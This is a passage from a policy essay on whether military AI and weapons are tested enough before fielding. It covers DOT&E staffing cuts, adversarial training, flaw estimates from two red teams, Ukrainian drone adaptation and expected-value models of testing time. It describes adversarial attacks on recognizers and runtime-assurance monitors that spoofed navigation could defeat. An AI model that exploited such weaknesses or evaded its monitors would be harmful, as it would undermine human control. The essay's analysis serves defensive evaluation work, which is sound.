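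Between December 2022 and September 2023, the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. DARPA said in 2024 that when the X-62A flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, the safety pilots never needed to switch the software off. If both accounts are right, less than a year of flying and rewriting fixed a problem that simulation had not revealed. But the flights mostly tested safety and trust, and they do not show how the software would cope with an enemy who jammed or deceived its sensors.

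Trials of that kind need the enemy's equipment, or good copies. According to the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), American ranges need more transmitters, and more kinds of them, to imitate an advanced opponent's radars, GPS jammers and data-link jammers. They also need movable full-size shells of enemy vehicles with realistic radar reflections, camouflage and decoys. Simulated threats are also scarce. Recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated, and DOT&E wrote that advanced adversaries develop weapons faster than Americans can build validated models of them.

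Even an inventive red team can therefore work with the wrong jammer. It may also be barred from attacking some targets. DOT&E reported that recent trials were limited by safety restrictions and by networks that were off-limits to cyber testers. Testers have good reasons for such rules, which help keep an exercise from crashing a real command network, but a rival will not follow them.

### From finding to fixing

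The most studied repair for image recognition is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it learns. In symbols, they choose the model's internal numbers θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y is its correct label, and δ is a change to the picture no larger than ε. The inner step searches for the δ that does the most harm. The outer step adjusts the model to do as well as possible despite that change. Every round of training includes a new attack, so the process takes several times as much computing as ordinary training.

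Madry and colleagues, who made adversarial training standard, tested it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) on small pictures of ten kinds of object. The attacker could change each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255, which a person can hardly see. A model with ordinary training labeled 95.2 percent of untouched pictures correctly and 3.5 percent of attacked ones. Adversarial training lowered the first figure to 87.3 percent and raised the second to 45.8 percent.

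The repair raises overall accuracy only if the rival attacks more than about 16 percent of the pictures. If the rival attacks a share a of them, the ordinary model's accuracy is 95.2·(1 − a) + 3.5·a, and the repaired model's is 87.3·(1 − a) + 45.8·a. The repair makes the system much better if the rival attacks at every opportunity, but worse if attacks are rare. Rivalry therefore supports the repair only if the rival uses this kind of attack often enough. Printed patches have worked poorly outdoors, which is a reason to doubt that a would often reach 16 percent for camera-based weapons.

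Later work has narrowed the gap without closing it. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74 percent accuracy under attack on the same pictures. They predicted that bigger models and more data would slowly raise this to a ceiling of about 90 percent. The ceiling exists partly because some attacked pictures no longer look like the original object, even to people.

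Adversarial training also protects only against the kinds of changes developers include in it, so training on small changes to each pixel does not protect against a tarpaulin over a turret. Fixing that takes more pictures of covered tanks, as with the striped trucks in Ukraine.

Repairs outside the AI model can take much longer. The Air Force has been running operational trials of the KC-46A tanker since May 2019. As of DOT&E's March 2026 report, testers could not finish them until Boeing upgraded part of the refueling boom and the cameras its operator uses to guide it. The AVCAD chemical agent detector finished its main operational test in August 2024. Its makers changed the software to detect agents better and raise fewer false alarms, and added a part to stop overheating. They scheduled a check of these changes with soldiers for the last quarter of 2025, more than a year after the test.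 As with German radar and Window, a red team that finds a flaw in three days does little to raise k, the rate of flaw removal in the earlier model, if the repair takes a year.

The best evidence for quick repair comes from network security. In 2025 DOT&E ran several "purple teaming" events, in which red teams broke into military networks while defenders worked beside them. The two sides shared what they found, and system owners repaired weaknesses almost at once. Navy ships with a cyber defense team aboard also reported more of the red teams' intrusions than before, so the exercises probably improved the crews as well as the software.

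Yet many systems still fail. DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable in fiscal year 2025 and found the other six wholly or partly unsurvivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. Over the previous nine years it judged 40 of 132 survivable. Twelve systems are too few to show that survivability is improving.

Flaws in AI models are harder to repair than most network weaknesses. An administrator can confirm that an open port has been closed, but a developer who retrains a recognizer knows only that it now resists the attacks in its training data.

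### Fewer independent testers

DOT&E approves the services' plans for operational trials and writes its own judgment of the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shed all functions that the law did not require and to cut its staff. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, add up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. (Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a starting figure of 126, which GAO's table does not support.)

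The cyber group fell from ten positions to five and then recovered to nine, but the land warfare group fell from 19 to four and recovered only to five.

DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 a year later. Some programs left because they had finished testing, merged or ended, so the cuts don't explain the whole drop. AVCAD left in July 2025, before its changes had gone through the check with soldiers, because DOT&E considered its development stable.

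Oversight of testing is thinnest in the Pentagon's fastest programs. In February 2026, according to Defense News, DOT&E oversaw about 15 of roughly 110 efforts in the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding weapons quickly. DOT&E staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could choose this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. They also reported having to oversee programs outside their expertise, with particular gaps in electronic warfare. Those gaps matter because jamming has the strongest combat record of any method a rival could use. GAO described a higher risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify a case.

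The quality of tests had not visibly fallen by the end of September 2025. DOT&E rated 16 of 26 tests adequate in that fiscal year, a share similar to that of the previous nine years. But the cuts came only four months before the year ended, when many of the tests were already under way. The office could not fully judge a system in ten of its 28 evaluations, because early fielding and early trials had not produced enough data. Faster fielding will probably make that more common.

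The effort is still small for AI. The office's cyber assessment program listed 72 events and campaigns for the year, only one of them under AI and machine learning. In October 2024 the program took part in a Navy event at Crane, Indiana, that paired attacking and defending AI tools. It also held three working groups on methods for testing AI, and several organizations have asked it for help in 2026. DOT&E wrote that it needs more people who understand software and data analysis, and that its cyber red teams need more AI expertise.

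Project offices have gaps too. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which NPR described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after fielding. The survey concerned the department's guidelines on responsible AI, so it offers little evidence about enemy attacks, and ten projects are too few to represent 300 precisely. But a team can't retest a system after each update if nobody is monitoring it.

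Hegseth defended accepting more risk in buying weapons in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The National Academies committee agreed with part of the complaint behind this. It expected unnecessary delays if AI requirements were treated like hardware requirements, and thought the Air Force might even discard AI that tested better than expected because it missed some narrow requirement. It recommended matching new software to existing requirements, as Project Maven did with software for analyzing drone video. The committee also found that nobody below the Air Force secretary and the service chiefs had the authority to change how the whole department tests AI.

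Unlike cutting rules, cutting testers does not make a given test finish any sooner. The earlier model shows how much testing speed matters. With an 80 percent chance of exploitation, and B and L both at 10, doubling k from 0.2 to 0.4 has these effects.

| Monthly cost of delay | Best length of testing, k = 0.2 | System's value | Best length of testing, k = 0.4 | System's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
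| 0.3 | 9.3 months | 5.7 | 6.4 months | 7.3 |
| 1.2 | 2.4 months | 1.2 | 2.9 months | 3.5 |

In the first row, faster testing gets the system into use three months sooner and makes it more valuable. In the second, where delay is very harmful, the system's value nearly triples. So more testers, ranges and automated attacks are worth having under either side's assumptions. Hegseth expected his cuts to save $300 million a year, or 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the department later proposed for 2027.

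### Attacks that nobody imagined

Geist and Lohn conceded that an inventive enemy will do something the testers never considered. Testers can still estimate how much they are missing by having two teams search separately.

Two teams that test the same system separately can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds ten, with six on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws. That puts the total near 20, and since the teams have found 16 between them, about four remain. If only two flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, and about 40 would remain. Teams with the same training will tend to find the same flaws, which makes the estimate too low, so the two teams should be as different as possible.

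A rival may need only a few remaining flaws. If developers have fixed 80 percent of the flaws, and the rival's attacks use flaws picked at random, each attack has a one-in-five chance of working, the same as the soldiers' tricks described earlier. A rival with ten attacks would then probably have at least one that works.

The browser evidence that Axelrod and Iliev cited is even worse for testing. If other people so rarely rediscover a weakness, a military that fixes its own flaws will seldom fix the one its rival is holding. AI systems seem to differ, at least for simple flaws. KataGo's developer and the researchers who attacked it found the ring weakness separately, and Marines needed about a day to think of the cardboard box. Testing should therefore work well against tricks that most opponents would think of, but much less well against an unusual attack that a well-funded rival has calculated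 in secret and saved for a war.

Designers can limit the damage from such attacks without knowing the method. The Department of Defense guidebook includes runtime assurance, in which a simple program that engineers can check thoroughly monitors a complicated one and takes over if the complicated one crosses a set limit. A drone blocked from striking outside a boundary will strike only inside it whatever method the enemy uses, as long as the drone has its correct location. Spoofed navigation signals could defeat this protection, so the monitor also needs testing against an opponent. Runtime assurance can't help a recognition system detect a hidden tank.

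### Whether test reports teach the enemy

In the summer of 2026 the Pentagon acted on another objection, that published test results help an adversary. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal and that the reports moved to a network that requires a military access card. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* quoted the department's explanation that adversaries could use AI to combine unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

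Removing the reports did not make them secret. On August 17 POGO could still open them on the department's site by typing in their addresses, and it has since published copies. Any rival has had years to download them.

The removal may also be illegal. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the department in August that the law requires an unclassified version of any classified DOT&E report at the same time (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). POGO pointed to a separate law that requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported that critics suspected the department wanted less scrutiny while it asked for record spending.

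The department's concern is still reasonable. A Chinese planner who read the latest annual report would learn that American ranges have too few copies of modern jammers, and might guess which attacks American testers have never tried. But DOT&E already keeps the most sensitive details out of its public reports. For example, its findings on the F-22 fighter's cyber weaknesses are in a classified report.

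Publishing test results helps to the extent that questions from members of Congress and the press get flaws fixed. Suppose that, in secret, developers fix half of the flaws that testers find, and the rival discovers 40 percent of the rest without help. The rival then learns of 20 percent of the flaws. If publication lets the rival exploit 90 percent of the flaws that stay unfixed, it is worthwhile only if developers fix more than about 78 percent of them. That standard is hard to meet for a specific flaw in an AI model. It is easier to meet for a general finding that a program skipped its tests, because such a finding gives a rival little to work with.

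The objection is to publishing test results, and a military can test without publishing them. But secrecy inside the organization is also dangerous. The Luftwaffe, for example, kept the results of its foil trials from the engineers who might have fixed its radar. A system's developers and users need to see its red team's findings, even if nobody else does.

Testers most need to protect working attacks, such as a pattern that hides a vehicle from an American recognizer or a sentence that misleads an American model, because a rival who stole one would not have to search for it. In 2025, the Army's test command and DOT&E began checking how well the Army's testers protect their systems and data. They are sending the testers fake phishing messages and assessing the physical security of the testers' facilities. The Army will be the first service to examine its own test organization in this way.

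## Whether fast updating in the field can replace testing before fielding

Even a well-staffed test program takes time, and the sixth premise is that this delay does less harm than the loss it prevents. Advocates of speed could simply reply that delay does more harm, but their stronger argument is that a force could do most of its testing in the field, where it would see a system fail against a real enemy and could repair it before the enemy gained much.

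### The case for learning by fielding

The Department of War adopted this idea in its January 2026 strategy, which calls for feedback from operators within days and for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". One of its projects, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes a memorandum in which Hegseth set a similar goal for everyone involved in buying weapons.

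The best reason for fielding early is that a real enemy does things testers can't copy. American test ranges are short of modern jammers, while a drone unit at the front meets them every day. Kyiv Post's *‘Ukraine Effect’ Stress-Testing US Defense Procurement* reported that even the drones Ukraine loses produce data for new designs, tactics and countermeasures. Two former directors of operational testing, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), concede part of the point in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*. They wrote that "no test fully anticipates a wily opponent", so engineers must also be able to change a system quickly.

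Test results also go out of date. In April 2024 Brave1 held a competition for interceptor drones, which destroy other drones. Entries had to engage targets flying at up to 150 kilometers an hour, according to Defence24's *Race for the skies*. By August 2026 Russia was launching about 2,850 drones a month, up from about 450 in June, at speeds between 240 and 500 kilometers an hour, according to Ukrainian military data in Outlook India's *Russia’s Jet-Powered Drones Surge, Exposing Ukraine’s Air-Defence Gap*. An interceptor that had passed every test against the 2024 requirement might have been too slow to catch any of these drones.

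Troops who are waiting for a new tool have to use the old one. Michael (2026), in *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael on Science and Technology Posture*, told a House subcommittee that nine writers in the 18th Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write an operations order, the detailed plan for its operations, in six weeks instead of the usual six to nine months. The order was for an exercise, and Michael did not say how good it was. But if the corps had waited a year for testers to approve the tool, it would have spent that year writing orders the old way.

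Certification can also cause pointless delay. In The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), Lyuba Shipovich, who runs a Ukrainian charity that supplies the army with technology, said that certifying a mobile drone-repair workshop took nine months, even though her group had written the criteria itself.

Speed has helped Ukraine as a whole, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, which credits continuing innovation with reversing recent Russian gains. Two of its three writers, Horowitz and Kahn, also ran the experiments on deference to AI, so they know how people can misuse these systems.

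Advocates of speed can add that the rival's AI is fragile too. Chinese experts have worried about this themselves, and a technology company's opinion piece on Fox News complained that China has "far less governance around the responsible development of AI". If both sides field flawed systems, the side that repairs its own faster should have the advantage. But the rival's fragility also partly undercuts the claim that delay is dangerous, because an American force that fields its AI six months later loses less by waiting if Chinese military AI often fails. Chinese flaws are a good reason to pay people to attack Chinese systems, but American systems would still have flaws of their own.

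### How quickly Russia and Ukraine adapt

Published estimates of how long a new drone or radio stays useful in Ukraine range from weeks to months. The Strategist gives the most precise figures but cites no source for them. Gândul's *Dronele termice de pe frontul ucrainean, semnal de alarmă pentru NATO*, a Romanian summary of an analysis by the journalist David Axe, quotes two specialists. Dagens' *Ukraine’s drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard* reports the view of David Petraeus, a former CIA director.

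| Source of the estimate | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The Strategist | About seven months in 2022, three to four in 2024, four to six weeks by early 2025 | Time before the army replaces a new technology |
| Samuel Bendett, of the think tank CNA | Two weeks to three months | Cycle for developing drones and defenses against them |
| David Kirichenko, a war correspondent | Usually a few months, sometimes a few weeks | Cycle of adaptation and countermeasures |
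| David Petraeus | Under a week for software, every few weeks for hardware | How often updates arrive |

None of these figures shows how long a drone would have kept working without changes. An army may replace a working drone because a better one is available, and software that is updated every week may have needed updating only every other month. Patt's claim that a new weapon is at its best for about two weeks is at the low end of the range.

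Most specific cases took longer. In 2023 small attack drones mainly used two radio bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they operated anywhere from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews. Jammers had to cover a much wider range and still left gaps along the front. Some drones now trail a fiber-optic cable instead of using a radio link, which the Lowy Institute says has severely limited the effect of electronic warfare.

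Ukraine also needed months to deal with the faster Russian drones. Muchitsch (2026), in *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*, reported that Ukraine's interception rate against them rose from 50–60 percent in the summer to 77.4 percent by the start of December, which roughly halved the share that got through.

In November 2025 Russian vehicles attacked near the city of Pokrovsk in dense fog, because most Ukrainian drones had ordinary daylight cameras that could not see through it. Ukraine then fitted many more drones with heat-sensing cameras. By Axe's account this ended the Russian advantage, and Russian gains fell from about 27 square miles a day at the start of December to 4 at the end, though other things may have slowed the Russians too. One foggy morning on a test range would have revealed the cameras' weakness. But if Ukraine already knew about it and was short of heat-sensing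 cameras, no test would have helped.

Ukraine tests before fielding, even under this pressure. In early July 2026, its military gathered a large group of manufacturers to try out new interceptors against the faster drones. Several interceptors became hard to control at speeds that sometimes exceeded 400 kilometers an hour, and others crashed into fields and forests. The military found these problems in a trial rather than while defending a city.

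How much of a weapon's useful life is lost to testing depends on why the weapon stops being useful. If the enemy has to see a weapon before countering it, its useful life starts at first use. A drone with six weeks of useful life still has six weeks after a month of secret trials, though the troops have gone without it for that month. If the enemy is changing anyway, as Russia did by building faster drones, the same drone loses useful life during the trials and has two weeks left when they end. Estimates of short cycles are therefore a much better argument against long testing when the enemy is changing anyway.

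### What updating requires

Learning by fielding works in Ukraine partly because troops notice when something goes wrong. For example, a pilot knows at once when the video turns to static. Ukrainian pilots also earn points for kills, which gives the government data for comparing units and training AI, though kill records contain little information about why other drones missed.

The maker also has to be able to change the system quickly, as the maker of JDAM did after Russian jamming and the maker of Excalibur did not. Ukrainian analysts concluded that the existing versions of Excalibur had "lost" their potential, the Sun Journal reported. Ukraine's decentralized buying has also produced what The Strategist calls a zoo of incompatible systems, so a fix for one drone may not work on another. The variety also has an advantage, because a Russian countermeasure that defeats one model may not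 defeat the rest.

Updates can also introduce new bugs by accident, which Schmidt and Guertin call a known issue. If each monthly update had a 5 percent chance of adding a serious fault, a system would have a 46 percent chance of getting at least one in a year. An enemy who corrupted an update could reach every copy of the system at once. A force that updates quickly therefore needs a way to return to the previous version just as quickly.

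Finally, the force has to survive its early losses, and the war has to last long enough for the repaired system to make up for them.

### A cheap drone in a long war

Small attack drones in Ukraine meet all of these requirements. Ukraine used more than 200,000 a month on average in 2025, according to Molloy, so a version that fails for two weeks wastes about 4 percent of a year's drones.

Suppose each version of a Ukrainian drone works for six weeks before Russia counters it, and Ukraine needs two weeks to field a repair. The drones then work 75 percent of the time. If each repair took nine months, like the certification of Shipovich's workshop, they would work 13 percent of the time, and each version would have to last more than two years to match the faster schedule. Real drones rarely fail completely, so these figures exaggerate the difference, but they show why Ukrainian units have little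 patience with long approvals.

A short test can still be worthwhile. Adding a week of trials to each two-week repair is worth it if the new version then lasts at least nine weeks instead of six. Adding three days is worth it if the version lasts about nine days longer. Testing an update against tarpaulins, smoke and a few frequencies could plausibly add nine days, but a three-month evaluation probably could not add enough time to be worth the delay.

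### Missiles in the first days of a war over Taiwan

Suppose a force has 1,000 long-range missiles and fires 100 a day at an invasion fleet. Normally 60 percent would hit, but the enemy has prepared a jamming method that cuts this to 10 percent. With no repair, 100 missiles hit instead of 600. If commanders take three days to confirm the problem and two more to send out new software, 350 hit. If the repair takes about three months, as it did for JDAM, it arrives long after the last missile is fired on day ten.

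Commanders could hold back the remaining missiles until the repair is ready, but the fleet would keep advancing. Quick repairs are possible in principle. In 2024, the Navy updated the software of its Aegis combat system on ships at sea, drawing on Houthi attacks. But those attacks went on for months, which gave the Navy more time than commanders would have against an invasion fleet.

Advocates of speed could argue that a short war also gives the enemy no time to adapt. Russia took months to blunt Excalibur, and a ten-day war might end while the missiles were still a surprise. This is a fair point about a weapon the enemy has never faced, but it is much weaker for one that uses GPS, because China has had years to study such weapons and has seen how Russia jammed them. A patient rival would also save its best attack for the start of a major war, when the force would have the least time to respond.

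The long peace before such a war reduces the expected loss from delaying the missiles to test them. Suppose a war is equally likely to begin in any of the next 100 months, and the missiles are worth 10 when it comes. Delaying them by a month then loses 0.1 on average, a third of the lower figure used earlier for the loss from delay. The force can also field the missiles while testers fire a few against jammers, then update the rest in storage. It would still learn after fielding, but from its own trials instead of the enemy's first attack.

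### A targeting assistant whose errors nobody sees

The crew that fires a missile may see it miss, but when a targeting assistant proposes the wrong building, the bomb hits that building and the strike looks like a success.

Suppose a rival has found a way to make the assistant choose 20 wrong targets a day, and 2 percent of these errors are later discovered, which produces one report every two and a half days. A single report looks like an ordinary mistake, so developers might need ten before they see a pattern. Ten reports would take 25 days, and by then the force would have struck 500 wrong targets. The 2026 campaign against Iran lasted 38 days, so a delay of that length would have covered about two-thirds of it.

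Michael's operations order raises the same difficulty in a milder form. If it ran to more than 2,000 pages, as the old orders did, each of the nine writers had to produce and check about seven pages every working day. That is manageable, but even a careful reader can miss a plausible mistake about a distant bridge. Kane and Chaudhry wrote that reliability varies enormously by task. They cited a 2025 benchmark in which leading language models made things up on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark tested older models than those now in use, but it suggests that users can't infer how reliable a model is on one kind of question from its answers to another.

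Replacing the model every month makes this worse. Lessons from the field may not apply to a new model, which is the same objection that advocates of speed correctly raise about old test results. If developers need 25 days to see a pattern and the next model arrives on day 30, they have five days to use what they learned. They may then have to start collecting evidence again, without knowing whether the new model has the same flaw.

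### The model with repairs

The earlier model assumed that a rival who exploited a flaw took away the system's whole benefit B and also caused the full loss L. If the military can repair the flaw, the harm stops there. Let ρ be the share of the war during which the flaw does harm, and assume that harm builds up evenly. The expected value becomes

V(T) = B − q0·e^(−kT)·x·ρ·(B + L) − cT

A force that holds ρ to a quarter cuts L from 10 to 2.5 and keeps three-quarters of the benefit it would otherwise have lost.

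The first month of testing is worthwhile only if k·q0·x·ρ·(B + L) is greater than c, the harm from a month of delay. With the earlier values (k = 0.2, q0 = 0.6, x = 0.8, B = L = 10), fielding at once is best if ρ is below 16 percent when c is 0.3, or below 62.5 percent when c is 1.2. So in a desperate war, even fairly slow updating can replace months of testing.

The next table applies the formula to the three examples. The drone's ρ is 0.25 because it is out of action for two weeks in every eight. The missiles' ρ is 1 because no repair arrives in time. The targeting assistant's ρ is 0.66, or 25 days out of 38, and its L is 50 because a whole force relies on it. In the last row, planners rework a random 50 of each day's 1,000 targets by the old method. They find about one wrong target a day, so they find ten in ten days instead of 25 days.

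| Example | ρ | L | Monthly cost of delay (c) | Best length of testing | Value with no testing | Value at best length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap drone, long war | 0.25 | 10 | 1.2 | None | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Missile stock | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 14.8 months | 0.4 | 8.0 |
| Targeting assistant | 0.66 | 50 | 0.3 | 12.7 months | −9.0 | 4.7 |
| Targeting assistant, with daily checks | 0.26 | 50 | 0.3 | 8.1 months | 2.4 | 6.1 |

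For the drone, updating works so well that the best length of testing under the formula is zero. But that result assumes the usual slow testing. A three-day trial by inventive soldiers, at a cost of 0.12, would be worth it if it cut the chance of a serious flaw from 60 percent to 57. For the assistant, daily checks help a lot even without testing, and they shorten the best length of testing by more than four months.

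Assuming that harm builds up at an even rate favors updating. An enemy can save its trick for the day of a major assault, when two weeks of failure might lose a town that the repaired drones can't win back. In the formula, ρ would then be close to 1 however quickly the repair came.

### Testing and fielding at the same time

Several specialists want something between long trials before fielding and a purely field-driven approach. Shanahan's proposal fits the drone best. He expects updates "in hours and days, not months and years", and suggested that qualified testers in combat units might wear a special patch, as graduates of the Air Force Weapons School do (Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Air Force's test pilot school has already held its first course on testing AI, with Stanford University. A tester in a drone unit could try an update against real jamming in a morning and reject it if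 it did worse than the old version. The same tester could do little about a targeting assistant, because the unit itself would record its wrong targets as hits. Units would also have to share their findings, or the enemy could use the same trick against each of them in turn.

Wallin would scale testing to the type of system. His examples were a personnel tool and a weapon, which suggests sorting systems by how directly they kill. Judging by the examples here, how soon someone would notice and repair a failure also matters. So a drone that carries a warhead might need only a few days of adversarial testing, while a targeting assistant that doesn't control a weapon might need most of a year.

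Schmidt and Guertin want testing to be continuous. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (2025), they imagined frontline units as "living testbeds", but only in a "controlled and reversible way". In their later paper, they proposed automatically rerunning earlier tests after every software change and giving each new version to a few users first, so that developers could withdraw it if it malfunctioned. They also argued that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to use a system when nobody has told them its limits.

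Schmidt and Guertin acknowledge that much of the automation continuous testing needs is still at the prototype stage, and that simulations can't yet replace live trials. The simulator built to test the F-35 fighter in realistic combat became usable only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, when the problems testers found cost more to fix. Schmidt and Guertin also want Congress to require enough time for operational trials, even if this delays first fielding. On new weapons, they are therefore closer to the advocates of testing before fielding than the word "continuous" suggests.

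Kane and Chaudhry think the Pentagon was right to remove internal barriers to AI and now needs the staff, rules and infrastructure to evaluate what it adopts. As evidence that removing barriers isn't enough, they point out that the department missed its own July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. They also note that the June presidential memorandum made assurance one of its pillars without specifying which office would be responsible for it.

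CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* describes uplift studies, which such an office could run. People would do the same task with and without AI, and comparing the results would expose errors that nobody sees in use. To reliably detect that a new model had doubled the share of wrong targets from 2 to 4 percent, testers would need about 1,100 cases with known answers for each model. Preparing the cases might take months, but testers could reuse them for every later release as long as they kept them from the companies that train the models.
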